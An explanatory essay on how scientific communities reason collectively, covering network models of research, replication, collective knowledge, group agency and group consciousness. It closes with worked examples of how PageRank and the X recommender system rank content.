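Researchers influence one another's choices through their results as well as through competition. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that sharing results more widely can make a community less reliable. He gave the example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one that they understand well. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so only the last two try the new one.

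The new treatment is better, but both researchers are unlucky and get slightly discouraging results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four researchers see both results, Bayes's rule multiplies each person's odds by (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 4/9. The most optimistic researcher drops from 0.66 to 0.46, and the others are lower still. All four now use the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never find out that they were wrong. The chance of two unlucky results is 0.4² = 16 per cent. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake.

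Zollman then simulated small communities with different patterns of contact. Researchers arranged in a ring, each hearing from only two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than researchers who heard from everyone, but took much longer.

This Zollman effect appears only when the problem is very hard. In the original simulations, the old treatment succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. A researcher who tries the new treatment 1,000 times can expect one extra success, while luck alone typically moves the total by about 16. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with other numbers (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared when it succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time.

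The ring's advantage in accuracy also shrinks as the community grows, since more researchers produce more data. With 100 researchers and the original 0.1-point difference between treatments, those who heard from everyone reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time, after 20 rounds on average. The ring always reached it, but took 1,977 rounds. For patients, the small gain in accuracy would probably not be worth the delay.

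Rosenstock and colleagues add that there are better remedies than keeping scientists ignorant of one another's data. Some researchers can keep testing the unpopular option, or everyone can demand more evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory. Zollman similarly writes in his survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), that diversity of opinion matters little for easy problems but helps with difficult ones. He cites several experiments in which groups sometimes searched better when their members had less information about one another. It may be best to limit contact only at first. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), groups whose members explore independently and then gradually form more connections can beat groups with any fixed pattern of contact.

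Scientists can also share the wrong sort of information. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates the eighteenth-century dispute between chemists who thought burning releases a substance called phlogiston and those who thought it takes up oxygen. Half of the simulated chemists measured gas uptake, and the other half measured the change in mass, which pointed clearly to oxygen. When the two groups exchanged only their estimates under each theory, those measuring gas still preferred phlogiston. When they also exchanged how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

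### A particle and a proof

In 2015 the teams behind ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. The paper had more than 5,000 authors. Measuring this one number took more kinds of expertise than one person could learn, from building detectors to statistics.

The work was also deliberately duplicated. Two teams with differently designed detectors are less likely to make the same mistake, and averaging their results reduces random error. If two independent measurements are each uncertain by 0.4 units, their average is uncertain by 0.4 ÷ √2, or about 0.28. Averaging doesn't remove errors that both teams share, such as a mistake in a theoretical calculation they both use.

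Large collaborations also create a problem of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla on who can vouch for research by people whose methods and standards are mostly opaque to their collaborators. Perhaps no individual can, whether or not we say that the collaboration itself knows the mass.

Mathematicians tried a looser form of organisation in 2009. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone interested to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem is about something like noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. For any fixed share of the cells, however small, a player who fills that share must complete a line somewhere if the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved this with advanced tools from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary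 argument.

Participants in this first Polymath project posted short, unfinished ideas for others to build on, much as each agent in Hong and Page's simulation starts where the last one stopped. They found the main argument within weeks and later published it under the shared name D. H. J. Polymath. The project suited a group because mathematicians can check a proposed step and discard it if it fails. Participants also avoided the usual race for priority, although the public comments showed who had contributed what.

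Polymath is weaker evidence than the Higgs measurement that a group can do what no individual could. Several participants were among the best mathematicians alive, and one of them might have found the proof alone, given more time. A single mathematician can also check the whole proof. No one person can check all the evidence for the Higgs result, because it includes how two enormous machines were built and calibrated as well as the published analysis.

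### Mistakes that last

Scientists check only some experimental results by repeating the experiments and accept many others on trust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Yet many people trust experimental science because they believe that other scientists repeat the experiments. The encyclopedia cites work by John Ioannidis and collaborators showing that researchers rarely attempt replications and that contradicted results persist in the literature. It also describes a widespread lack of replicability in psychology and biomedical research, though researchers disagree about its causes and seriousness.

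Honest research can produce many false findings. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their experiments confirm 80 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. They will get 80 correct positive results and 45 wrong ones, so 36 per cent of their positive findings will be false. If journals print mainly positive results, roughly the same share of published findings will be false.

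Suppose that other laboratories repeat those 125 experiments with the same accuracy. About 64 true findings and two false ones will pass again. The second round takes an eighth as many experiments as the first and removes nearly all the false findings, but it also rejects 16 true ones.

That looks well worth doing, but the priority rule gives scientists little reason to do it, since a person who repeats an experiment comes second by definition. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) argues that the rule systematically discourages replication, and that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of it relies on strong hidden assumptions about whether findings replicate. A second success adds little if everybody can rely on the first, but it adds a lot if the first has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. So the incentive that gets scientists to try different methods can also leave too few of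 them checking each other's findings.

Successful replications can also mislead. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) points out that researchers in a mature field increasingly use the same assumptions, methods and data sets, so they become more likely to confirm one another's findings whether or not those findings hold more generally.

Some scientific errors last much longer than others. When two chemists announced "cold fusion" in 1989, other laboratories tried to reproduce it and failed, and most physicists lost interest within months. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claims of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism took 12 years to debunk, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

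Zollman describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor that may explain part of the delay. A new finding can interest anyone, but in their model only people who have already accepted the finding take up and pass on its retraction, so the retraction always has a smaller audience.

### Backing both sides

The scientific community's advantage over a single scientist is clearest on questions that need more evidence or more kinds of skill than one person could handle. It is much less clear in judging which of two theories deserves belief today.

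In the 1920s and 1930s most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move. Geophysicists had apparently shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large. A few geologists went on developing the theory anyway, most notably Alexander du Toit in South Africa. Most of their colleagues did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, about three decades after du Toit did.

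Alexander du Toit was right about continental drift, but that would have been hard to tell at the time. Joseph Priestley had been just as stubborn about phlogiston in the 1790s, when only a handful of chemists still hoped to revive it, and he was wrong. Kitcher thinks that chemistry and geology were both better off for having such people, even if each was being unreasonable by the evidence of the day. A person who has to choose between two theories may spend a career on the wrong one. A community can keep a few people working on the less likely theory without knowing in advance whether they are right, although it may take decades to find out.

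## Does the scientific community itself know, decide or feel anything?

People sometimes say that science changed its mind about geology in the 1960s. Most geologists did change their minds, but taken literally, the phrase means that the scientific community has a mind of its own, with beliefs that go beyond those of its members. Some philosophers have defended versions of this idea. They have also debated whether groups can make decisions or feel anything.

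### Finding a ship's position

Finding the position of a large ship entering harbour used to take several people. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described the method in a 1995 book about navigation on a US Navy ship, the *Palau*. One sailor measured the direction of a landmark on the right of the ship and another did the same on the left, and neither learned what the other saw. They reported to colleagues, who drew both lines on a chart and found the ship where the lines crossed. The philosopher Ronald Giere (2002), in *Distributed Cognition in Epistemic Cultures*, takes the case as a model for scientific work.

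The sailors use an alidade, a sighting instrument accurate to within one degree. With the naked eye, they would struggle to get within five. If a landmark is two kilometres away, a one-degree error shifts the line by about 35 metres. A five-degree error shifts it by about 175 metres, which could put the ship outside the channel.

Hutchins calls this distributed cognition, a cognitive process that several people and their instruments carry out together. Giere extends the idea to a run of the Large Hadron Collider. Perhaps a hundred people operate the equipment, each with specialised knowledge of one part of it. Together they collect data that no number of people could collect without the machines, and somebody can work out the mass of the Higgs boson from that data.

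### Who knows what an experiment finds?

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent years observing physicists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and biologists at another laboratory. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she concluded that no individual or small group produces the knowledge that comes out of a big physics experiment. She therefore considered the experiment itself, including its machines, to be the knower. Its members constantly test components and tell one another what they find, and she thought this conversation gave the experiment "a sort of consciousness". In molecular biology, where each researcher runs a separate project, she thought the individual was still the knower.

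Giere accepts most of her description but rejects the conclusion. In his view, she assumes that whatever produces knowledge must also have it. He calls an experiment a cognitive system because it produces knowledge, just as other systems produce transport or crops. He also doubts her contrast with biology. A biologist reading bands of DNA on X-ray film is already part of a distributed system, because she could not get the information by looking at the DNA itself. If distribution were enough to create a new knower, the biologist and her film would together count as a new knower.

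Giere prefers to say that an experiment "has shown" something to scientists, who then know the result in the ordinary sense. He judges ways of talking by which gives the best overall view of modern science, and doesn't think there is an objective fact about which is right.

But the ordinary sense is hard to apply, because no physicist can check all the evidence for the Higgs mass. It is therefore unclear why any of them knows it, rather than taking it on trust as the rest of us do. In *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, Uygun Tunç (2023) answers by distinguishing between producing knowledge and possessing it. A collaboration produces some evidence that supports the claim directly, such as a bump in a graph where theory predicts a particle. It also produces evidence that the direct evidence is sound, such as calibrations, error estimates and tests of rival explanations.

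If all this work is reliable, an individual member can know the result on three conditions: she must understand how the findings support the claim, have contributed to the research or at least to criticising it, and be able to learn whether her colleagues' checks have revealed a problem. An engineer who keeps the magnets cold but cannot judge how the data bear on the Higgs boson can read about the result but lacks this expert knowledge. On this account, many physicists know the mass of the Higgs boson, but the collaboration itself does not.

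In Uygun Tunç's view, the research process ends in a body of evidence, and individual people form beliefs afterwards. Adding a collective knower would explain nothing more. Publication is a separate process. At CERN, dedicated committees decide whether to publish, and their decision does not depend on how many members believe the result. Uygun Tunç's account works well for the Higgs boson, because plenty of living physicists understand the evidence. It also implies that a result nobody remembers is not known at all, which is harder to accept.

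### The paper that everybody forgot

The philosopher Alexander Bird imagines a scientist, Dr N., who publishes a finding in a reputable journal. After her death, everyone who read the paper forgets it, but Bird says the scientific community still knows what she found. He contrasts her with Dr Q., a recluse who dies with her results hidden away, so the community never knows them. The living scientists have the same thoughts in both cases, so if Bird is right, what a community knows does not depend only on what is in its members' heads.

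Mark Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* sets out conditions under which a scientific community knows something. The community must produce statements, as it does in journals, and have mechanisms, such as peer review, that make those statements more likely to be true. The statements must also influence what the community does or thinks next. If these conditions hold, the community knows a particular statement when it is true and the members who might need it can access it.

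Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored it until 1900. Bird's view suggests that biology as a field may have known the basic rules of inheritance for those 34 years, even though most biologists did not know them.

Jennifer Lackey objects that knowledge ought to make it reasonable to act. Suppose Dr N. showed that a drug is safe, and a panel of scientists who have never heard of her approves it. They happen to be right, but they are reckless. A community can act only through its members, so it has been reckless too, which it would not have been if it had known the drug was safe. Povich replies that acting on knowledge is different from acting in line with it by luck. A doctor who knows that a drug is safe but prescribes it because of a coin toss is reckless, yet she still knows. For the community to act on Dr N.'s finding, her paper has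 to help bring about the decision. Povich imagines this happening through software that searches old papers for sound results and passes them to a second program, which recommends a drug. An official then clicks "approve" without having heard of the finding.

In *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, Hiller and Randall discuss Lackey's case against automation of this sort. The 47 members of a United Nations commission each enter population data into a computer. The computer calculates that a birth rate is rising and sends the result to a newspaper, without any member being aware of it. If the members then had to vote on funding, the result would not affect their votes, because they wouldn't know about it. Hiller and Randall accept this, but point out that the commission could have agreed in advance to let the computer's figure settle the vote. The commission's knowledge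 would then guide its action, even if the person who pressed the button knew nothing about birth rates.

Lackey's second objection is that contrary beliefs could prevent a community from knowing something. Suppose nearly all scientists come to believe the opposite of what Dr N. found, and they teach it and approve drugs based on it. A person who firmly believes that something is false normally can't know that it is true. If the same applies to communities, they might know much less than Bird hopes, since scientists disagree a great deal. Povich answers that Dr N.'s paper could instead undermine the popular belief because it is reliable and easy to find, much as an easily recalled memory undermines a hasty opinion. If other published papers misleadingly support the popular view, the two sides may cancel out. Povich admits that this would make social knowledge rarer, but thinks any sensible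 account will have the same result where there is much disagreement.

Lackey also compares the forgotten paper to an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. The person whose desk it is on could find out about the crime, but does not yet know. Povich instead compares the paper to a memory that nobody is recalling at the moment.

Hiller and Randall suggest choosing between the letter and the memory by asking what the group has set itself up to do with its information. They adapt Lackey's story of three Chicago police officers. One knows that a boy called Jimmy is missing, another knows which T-shirt he had on, and a third has seen a child in that T-shirt walking through a park with a man. The officers have all the information between them, but the police don't know where Jimmy was seen because they have no way to put the reports together. If a working computer system collated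 the reports and printed an alert, the police would know even before anybody read it. They would not know if the system had broken down unnoticed, although every officer's mind would be the same in both cases.

Researchers keep journals and indexes so that later researchers can find old results. A police force that rarely opens its archive has no such arrangement, so Hiller and Randall would say that the scientific community knows some forgotten facts but that the police don't know about a clue in an old file. They think knowledge of a whole theory may require a consensus among living scientists, so they don't go as far as Bird.

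On this view, whether science knows something depends largely on whether people can retrieve it. A patient harmed by a drug could fairly complain that the danger was known if an ordinary search would have found the paper, but her complaint would be weaker if the only copy sat uncatalogued in a basement. Uygun Tunç would still object to the word "knows". She thinks that if a new dark age left the libraries standing but nobody who understood cosmology, nobody would know that the universe is expanding until somebody relearned the subject. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "know", and even Bird's answer does not require the community to be aware of anything.

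### How consistent people make an inconsistent group

A group making a decision can contradict itself even when none of its members does. Suppose three physicists have to decide whether to announce a new particle. They agree to announce it if and only if the signal is strong enough and they have ruled out a detector fault.

| | Is the signal strong enough? | Is a detector fault ruled out? | Should we announce? |
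|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's answers are consistent, the majority's are not, because a majority thinks each requirement is met and a majority also thinks the group should not announce. Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma and illustrates it with three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for an injury. The physicists could vote only on the final question and stay silent, or they could vote on each requirement, accept the conclusion that follows, and announce.

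With three requirements, a group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They will do it if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different requirement, and so votes against the plan. But each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the group approves the plan if it votes on the requirements separately.

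A better voting rule won't remove the problem. Pettit and Christian List proved that no rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of views from each member, count the members equally, decide each question only by the members' views on that question, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

Groups can sometimes ignore inconsistencies between their majority decisions, but Pettit argues that a group with a lasting purpose cannot do so for long, because its past decisions accumulate. He imagines a political party whose members vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they vote on whether to spend more on everything else. A majority might favour that too, which would make the party's budget inconsistent even if every member's own budget is consistent. To avoid ridicule and be taken seriously, the party must sometimes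 keep to its earlier commitments even when most of its members now want something else.

Pettit calls this "collectivising reason". Nobody can work out the judgments of a group that does it simply by counting its members' opinions, so he and List regard such a group as an agent with a mind of its own. Pettit adds that this claim does not commit him to any kind of collective consciousness.

### Who speaks for science?

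The conditions for group agency follow from this argument and from the conditions for agency in general. An agent pursues goals, guided by a picture of its surroundings, and adapts its actions when those surroundings change. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together but are not a group agent, because the way they are organised doesn't determine what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead.

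A group agent therefore needs:

- goals that it pursues in a range of circumstances, including ones that nobody planned for;
- a procedure for reaching judgments as a group and keeping them reasonably consistent over time;
- members who knowingly go along with the result, though they need not like it (some may only need the wages);
- a voice that the members accept as the group's, so that it can make commitments and keep them.

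A large physics collaboration probably passes. It has a research programme and adjusts it when a component fails. Nested working groups and panels review each analysis before a committee approves the paper. Members who privately doubt the result generally accept that the collaboration has announced it. Uygun Tunç denies that collaborations know anything, but is willing to treat them as agents for purposes such as giving credit or assigning blame for fraud.

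The scientific community as a whole fails, mostly on the second condition. No institution collects researchers' judgments on a question and issues an answer that they must all accept, and no one can make a promise on behalf of science. Two journals can publish contradictory papers in the same week, and neither has to withdraw its own. Povich sees retractions as a sign that the community tries not to believe what it does not know, but a journal can retract only its own papers. A national academy can issue a statement, and may well be a group agent itself, but chemists who disagree with it remain chemists and go on publishing.

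Pettit accepts that people speak metaphorically when they attribute attitudes to the bond market. Reporters who write that the market is worried about inflation are summing up what many traders did for their own reasons. If some traders bet on inflation and others bet against it, the market has no procedure for noticing the conflict and no need to resolve it. "Science now accepts that continents move" is the same sort of summary, although the evidence behind it is far better.

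The scientific community's lack of agency is not obviously a defect, as the case of continental drift suggests. Uygun Tunç notes that collaborations set their goals and methods in advance, which leaves members little room to go their own way, whereas a research field leaves plenty. So the scientific community may be good at finding things out partly because it is not an agent. Arguments about what a superintelligence would want don't clearly apply to it, though they may still apply to a company.

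### Are group agents only a manner of speaking?

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) argues that not even companies and committees are real agents. Like List and Pettit, Moen accepts a principle of parsimony that we should attribute no more mind to a system than its behaviour requires. List and Pettit think the discursive dilemma forces us to attribute a mind to the group, but Moen thinks the members' own aims explain everything the group does.

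Suppose the three physicists vote on the two requirements, and member B cares most about avoiding a false announcement. If everyone votes honestly, the group will announce. But B can foresee this and pretend to doubt that they have ruled out a detector fault. That requirement then fails by two votes to one, and the group stays silent. A chairperson who wanted silence could get it more simply by putting only the final question to the vote. Moen cites a well-known theorem that every voting procedure short of dictatorship is open to manipulation when there are at least three possible outcomes. Moen takes even honest votes to show something about what the members want, since they could have voted otherwise.

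Manipulation can also make a group look irrational. If two members out of three want to block a conclusion, they may vote down a premise that all three believe. Anyone who treats the group as one agent will wonder how it missed something so obvious, because the explanation is the two members' aim of blocking the conclusion.

List and Pettit compare a group's members to the neurons in a brain, since nobody explains a person's choices neuron by neuron. Moen replies that neurons don't vote strategically. That objection is fair for a committee of three but weaker for a collaboration of several thousand, where most members could not say how the others will vote, let alone outwit them. Studying such a collaboration's rules and past decisions would be a better way to predict what it will announce than interviewing everyone in it.

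Moen can accept this, because he agrees that treating groups as agents is often useful. He and Pettit disagree about whether such a useful description is also true. Pettit follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system is an agent if we can successfully interpret it as one, while Moen counts a group as an agent only if we can't explain what it does in terms of its members. A firm's competitors have to plan for what it will do next whether Pettit or Moen is right.

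### Squids, ants and the United States

A group could be an agent and still feel nothing. The best-known argument that some groups do have experiences is in Schwitzgebel's (2014) *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. He addresses it to materialists, who think that people have experiences because their matter is organised in the right way. He treats the United States as a physical thing spread over a large area, with people among its parts, and asks whether it has a stream of experience in addition to theirs.

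Schwitzgebel begins with an imaginary species of "supersquids" on a planet around the star Sirius. A supersquid's brain is spread among its thousand tentacles, which communicate by flashes of light. The tentacles can detach and hunt separately while the animal goes on thinking as one. Supersquids are as clever as humans and write philosophy about their own feelings. He thinks it would be prejudice to deny that they have feelings, so a conscious being does not have to be in one piece.

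His "antheads" look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. They think about ten times more slowly than humans, are excellent company and love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows who Shakespeare was. If antheads are conscious, a conscious being can have other animals as its parts. Most materialists also think that rabbits are conscious, so a conscious being need not be very clever.

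In the blog post *New Paper in Draft*, Schwitzgebel (2012) points out that the United States responds to its surroundings, keeps track of its own condition, issues reports about itself and criticises itself. If materialists attribute experience to squids and antheads because of these features, he sees no good reason to deny it to the United States. He admits that this conclusion is bizarre and leaves readers free to accept it, give up materialism, look for a relevant difference or trust this style of philosophy less.

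Science shares several of the features. It takes in information through telescopes and particle detectors, scientists exchange a great deal of it, and some of them study how often published findings fail to replicate. But science has no single, unified account of itself, and it rarely acts as a whole. Schwitzgebel chose the United States because he thought it the most plausible case, so he would presumably find science less convincing. His broader claim is only that, if materialism is true, some actual or easily arranged groups of people are probably conscious.

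### Minds inside minds

An obvious way to deny that a group is conscious is to say that one conscious being cannot be part of another. America would then not be conscious, because Americans are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam adopted a rule of this kind to avoid attributing pain to swarms of bees, but gave no further argument for it. Ned Block objected with a case in which a tiny conscious creature gets into somebody's brain and takes over the work of one neuron. Putnam's rule implies that the person would stop being conscious, even if she went on talking and behaving exactly as before.

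The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has a more principled version. His integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information, and that if one such system contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. According to Schwitzgebel, this implies that in a big enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, the electorate could integrate more information than any voter's brain. The postal vote that took it past that point would make every voter lose consciousness without anyone noticing.

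Schwitzgebel also considered objections from the philosophers Fred Dretske and David Chalmers. A later article, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel, 2016), described both as compatible with the idea that a system is not conscious if its behaviour depends too heavily, and in the wrong way, on a conscious being inside it. For example, a car with a driver steers around obstacles, but only the driver sees them. By this reasoning, the scientific community does not see anything either, since it responds to a new result only because individual scientists have read and understood it.

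François Kammerer turned a similar idea into a precise rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Roughly, a group is not conscious if it acts as if it were conscious only because some of its members have conscious thoughts about the group. This rules out the United States, because soldiers, voters and presidents have to think about the country to play their parts. An anthead's insects never think about the anthead, so it can still be conscious, and so can Block's traveller with a creature in her brain.

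Schwitzgebel replies by imagining Leo, who monitors video from part of an ocean trench for a conscious group that sees partly through him. On Monday Leo doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out and works as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly gives up, but continues because he doesn't want to let the group down. His thought about the group is now arguably necessary for his work, so Kammerer's rule implies that the group stops seeing that part of the trench, though neither the video nor the group's behaviour has changed. On Thursday he feels better, and the group's sight returns. Kammerer could say that Leo's thought was never strictly necessary, since he did the same job without it on Monday. But if "necessary" is that strict, the rule may never exclude anything.

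Oddly, Kammerer's rule may exclude the United States more clearly than it excludes science. A technician who sequences DNA has to think about DNA, but not about the scientific community. Editors and funding bodies do have to think about whole fields, so the answer would depend on whether the community could run without anyone doing so. Some peer reviewers also resemble Leo, because they finish a tedious report only out of duty to their field. If the rule does not exclude science, materialists would need some other reason to deny that science is conscious, but that would not prove it is conscious.

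Kammerer defends his rule on grounds of simplicity, arguing that we should not add a group mind if the members' thoughts already explain what the group does. Schwitzgebel answers that in principle cells explain what a person does and particles explain how a baseball breaks a window, yet people have minds and baseballs break windows. The group-level explanation is also sometimes simpler. For example, it is quicker to say that an army landed on a certain beach because the beach offered the clearest route to the capital than to list every private's reasons. This reply also bears on Moen, who uses a similar principle against group agents, because explaining a group's behaviour through its members does not by itself show that the group has no aims.

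Christian List accepts that groups can be agents, but in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018) he tentatively argues from Tononi's integrated information theory that they lack conscious experience. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that he reaches this conclusion too quickly, because a group could in principle integrate enough information to be conscious, though its experience would probably be very unlike that of its members.

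If feeling depends on integration, the scientific community is a poor candidate for it. A result may take months to appear in a journal, and most researchers will never read it. The navigation team on the *Palau*, a few sailors who call out bearings every few minutes, is a better candidate by that measure, but few people would say that even the team has feelings of its own.

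## Are search engines and recommender systems minds, or parts of a larger system?

A person who links to a web page or likes a post usually has some small purpose in mind, such as sending a friend a recipe. Search engines and recommender systems use billions of these acts to decide what everybody else sees first. Their results draw on more human judgments than anyone could read in a lifetime, which helps explain why some writers count these systems among the superintelligences that already exist. People who say "the algorithm" may mean the software, the company that runs it, or the whole crowd of people who use it, and these differ a good deal in what they can do and in whether they have aims.

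### How links become a ranking

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and two colleagues described their method for ranking web pages in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). They treated a link as a sign that somebody thought a page deserved attention, and gave more weight to links from pages that were themselves important. In a common version of the formula, the score of page *p* is:

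*PR*(*p*) = (1 − *d*) ÷ *N* + *d* × Σ [*PR*(*q*) ÷ *L*(*q*)]

Here *N* is the number of pages, the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*. With the constant *d* at its usual value of 0.85, the formula describes a surfer who clicks a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

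Suppose the whole web consists of a walking club, a map shop and a mountain weather forecast. The club links to the shop and the forecast, the shop links to the forecast, and the forecast links to the club. Since 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.05, the scores must satisfy:

- club = 0.05 + 0.85 × forecast
- shop = 0.05 + 0.85 × (club ÷ 2)
- forecast = 0.05 + 0.85 × (club ÷ 2 + shop)

Each score depends on the others, so a computer starts by giving every page a score of one third and then recalculates until the scores stop changing. After one round the club has 0.333, the shop 0.192 and the forecast 0.475. The scores settle at 0.388, 0.215 and 0.397. The club and the shop have one incoming link each, but the club scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from the forecast, which has the highest score and links to nothing else.

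The club secretary in this example linked to the forecast only to help the members stay dry, and nobody was voting on anything. But once a high ranking was worth money, people began making links to change rankings, and some built whole networks of pages solely for this purpose. Search companies have been trying to discount such links ever since.

A page's PageRank is also the same for every query, so a search engine needs other ways to match pages to what a person searches for. Early engines mostly compared the words in the query with the words on the page. Later ones added signals such as the searcher's location, the age of a page and which results people click. In 2019 Google began using a language model called BERT to interpret queries in which small words matter, such as the *to* that shows a traveller is going to the United States, not coming from it.

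Since 2024 Google has put AI-written answers above many of its results. Roughly, the software runs a search, passes text from some of the pages it finds to a language model, and displays the model's summary with links. The ranking therefore largely determines which text the model receives, and the searcher may never see the pages themselves. If the pages disagree, a summary can easily hide a disagreement that a list of links would leave visible. People who stop at the summary also click on fewer results, so the search engine has fewer human choices to learn from.

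### From 500 million posts to one screen

In an essay on aligning recommender systems with their users' values, Vendrov and Nixon treat search engines as a less central example of a recommender, because a searcher has to ask for something. The two technologies overlap, though. The social network X (formerly Twitter) has used a version of PageRank to estimate its users' reputations, according to its own list of its recommender system's components.

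In 2023, Twitter described the recommender behind its For You feed. Users were then posting about 500 million tweets a day. Each time a user opened the feed, the system first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions of recent ones. On average, half came from accounts the user followed.

Good posts by strangers are harder to find. Platforms commonly represent each user and each post as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for posts whose numbers resemble the user's. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes training two neural networks for this, one for users and one for items. Suppose there are just two numbers, one for cycling and one for tax. A keen cyclist might be (0.9, 0.1), a post about a mountain pass (0.8, 0.2) and a post about tax returns (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives 0.74 for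 the mountain pass and 0.18 for the tax returns, so the cyclist gets the mountain pass. (Real embeddings are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such tidy meanings.)

This step is rough but takes little computation. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains that platforms typically choose candidates with a simpler, less accurate version of the model that does the final ranking.

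That final model had about 48 million parameters at Twitter in 2023. For each candidate, it estimated ten probabilities for this particular user, such as the chance that she would like the post, reply to it or report it. It did not estimate whether the post was true or whether she would be glad to have seen it. The system then multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*p*₁₀

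Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the ten weights that Twitter published that year. They ran from −369 for a report to 75 for a reply that the post's author responds to. Suppose the candidates include a friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's provocative claim about a politician. With invented probabilities and five of the published weights, the scores are:

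| Response | Weight | Photograph: chance | Photograph: points | Claim: chance | Claim: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 2% | 0.270 | 8% | 1.080 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.8% | −0.592 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 | 0.04% | −0.148 |
| Score | | | 0.269 | | 0.385 |

The claim ranks first because the user is likely to reply to it. She is four times as likely to like the photograph as the claim, but likes add very little to the score. A small change in one prediction would reverse the order. If the predicted chance of negative feedback on the claim were 1 per cent instead of 0.8 per cent, its score would fall to 0.237, and the photograph would rank first.

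The system then adjusts the scores. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) finds that the older code has a default factor of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. This would cut the claim's score to 0.289, still just ahead. Filters remove posts by people she has blocked and keep one author from filling the screen, and then the system adds advertisements.

Whatever she does next becomes training data. If she scrolls past the claim, the model will predict slightly fewer replies from her and from people like her. But she can respond only to what she sees, so the system learns little about posts it never shows, just as Zollman's researchers learned nothing more about the treatment they had stopped using.

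### What X changed in 2026

X promised in 2023 to keep its published code up to date but, according to Social Media Today, did not. In January 2026 it released code for a rebuilt system, and larger releases followed in May and August. The new ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. According to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), from Elon Musk's company xAI, engineers adapted Phoenix from Grok-1, a language model xAI had released earlier.

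xAI wrote that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, in a passage quoted by helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*. Phoenix learns from what each user has done, so engineers no longer have to design its inputs one by one. Plenty of hand-set rules remain around the model, though. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, describes how an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent, with a floor of 25 per cent. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around position 15 or 16. This gives the system some evidence about a post it might otherwise never have tried.

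Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each post, and the code combines them in a weighted sum as before. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article about the release, lists the current weights. A like still counts 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply now counts 5 instead of 13.5, and a report −234 instead of −369. Copying a link, which was not on the 2023 list, counts 20. "Not interested" counts −43.2.

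With these weights and the same invented probabilities, the photograph scores 0.143 and the claim 0.006, if all the negative feedback consists of clicks on "not interested". So X could reverse the order without retraining the model or any change in what users like. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) similarly studies the spread of false posts using a simulated feed in which only the scoring rule varies.

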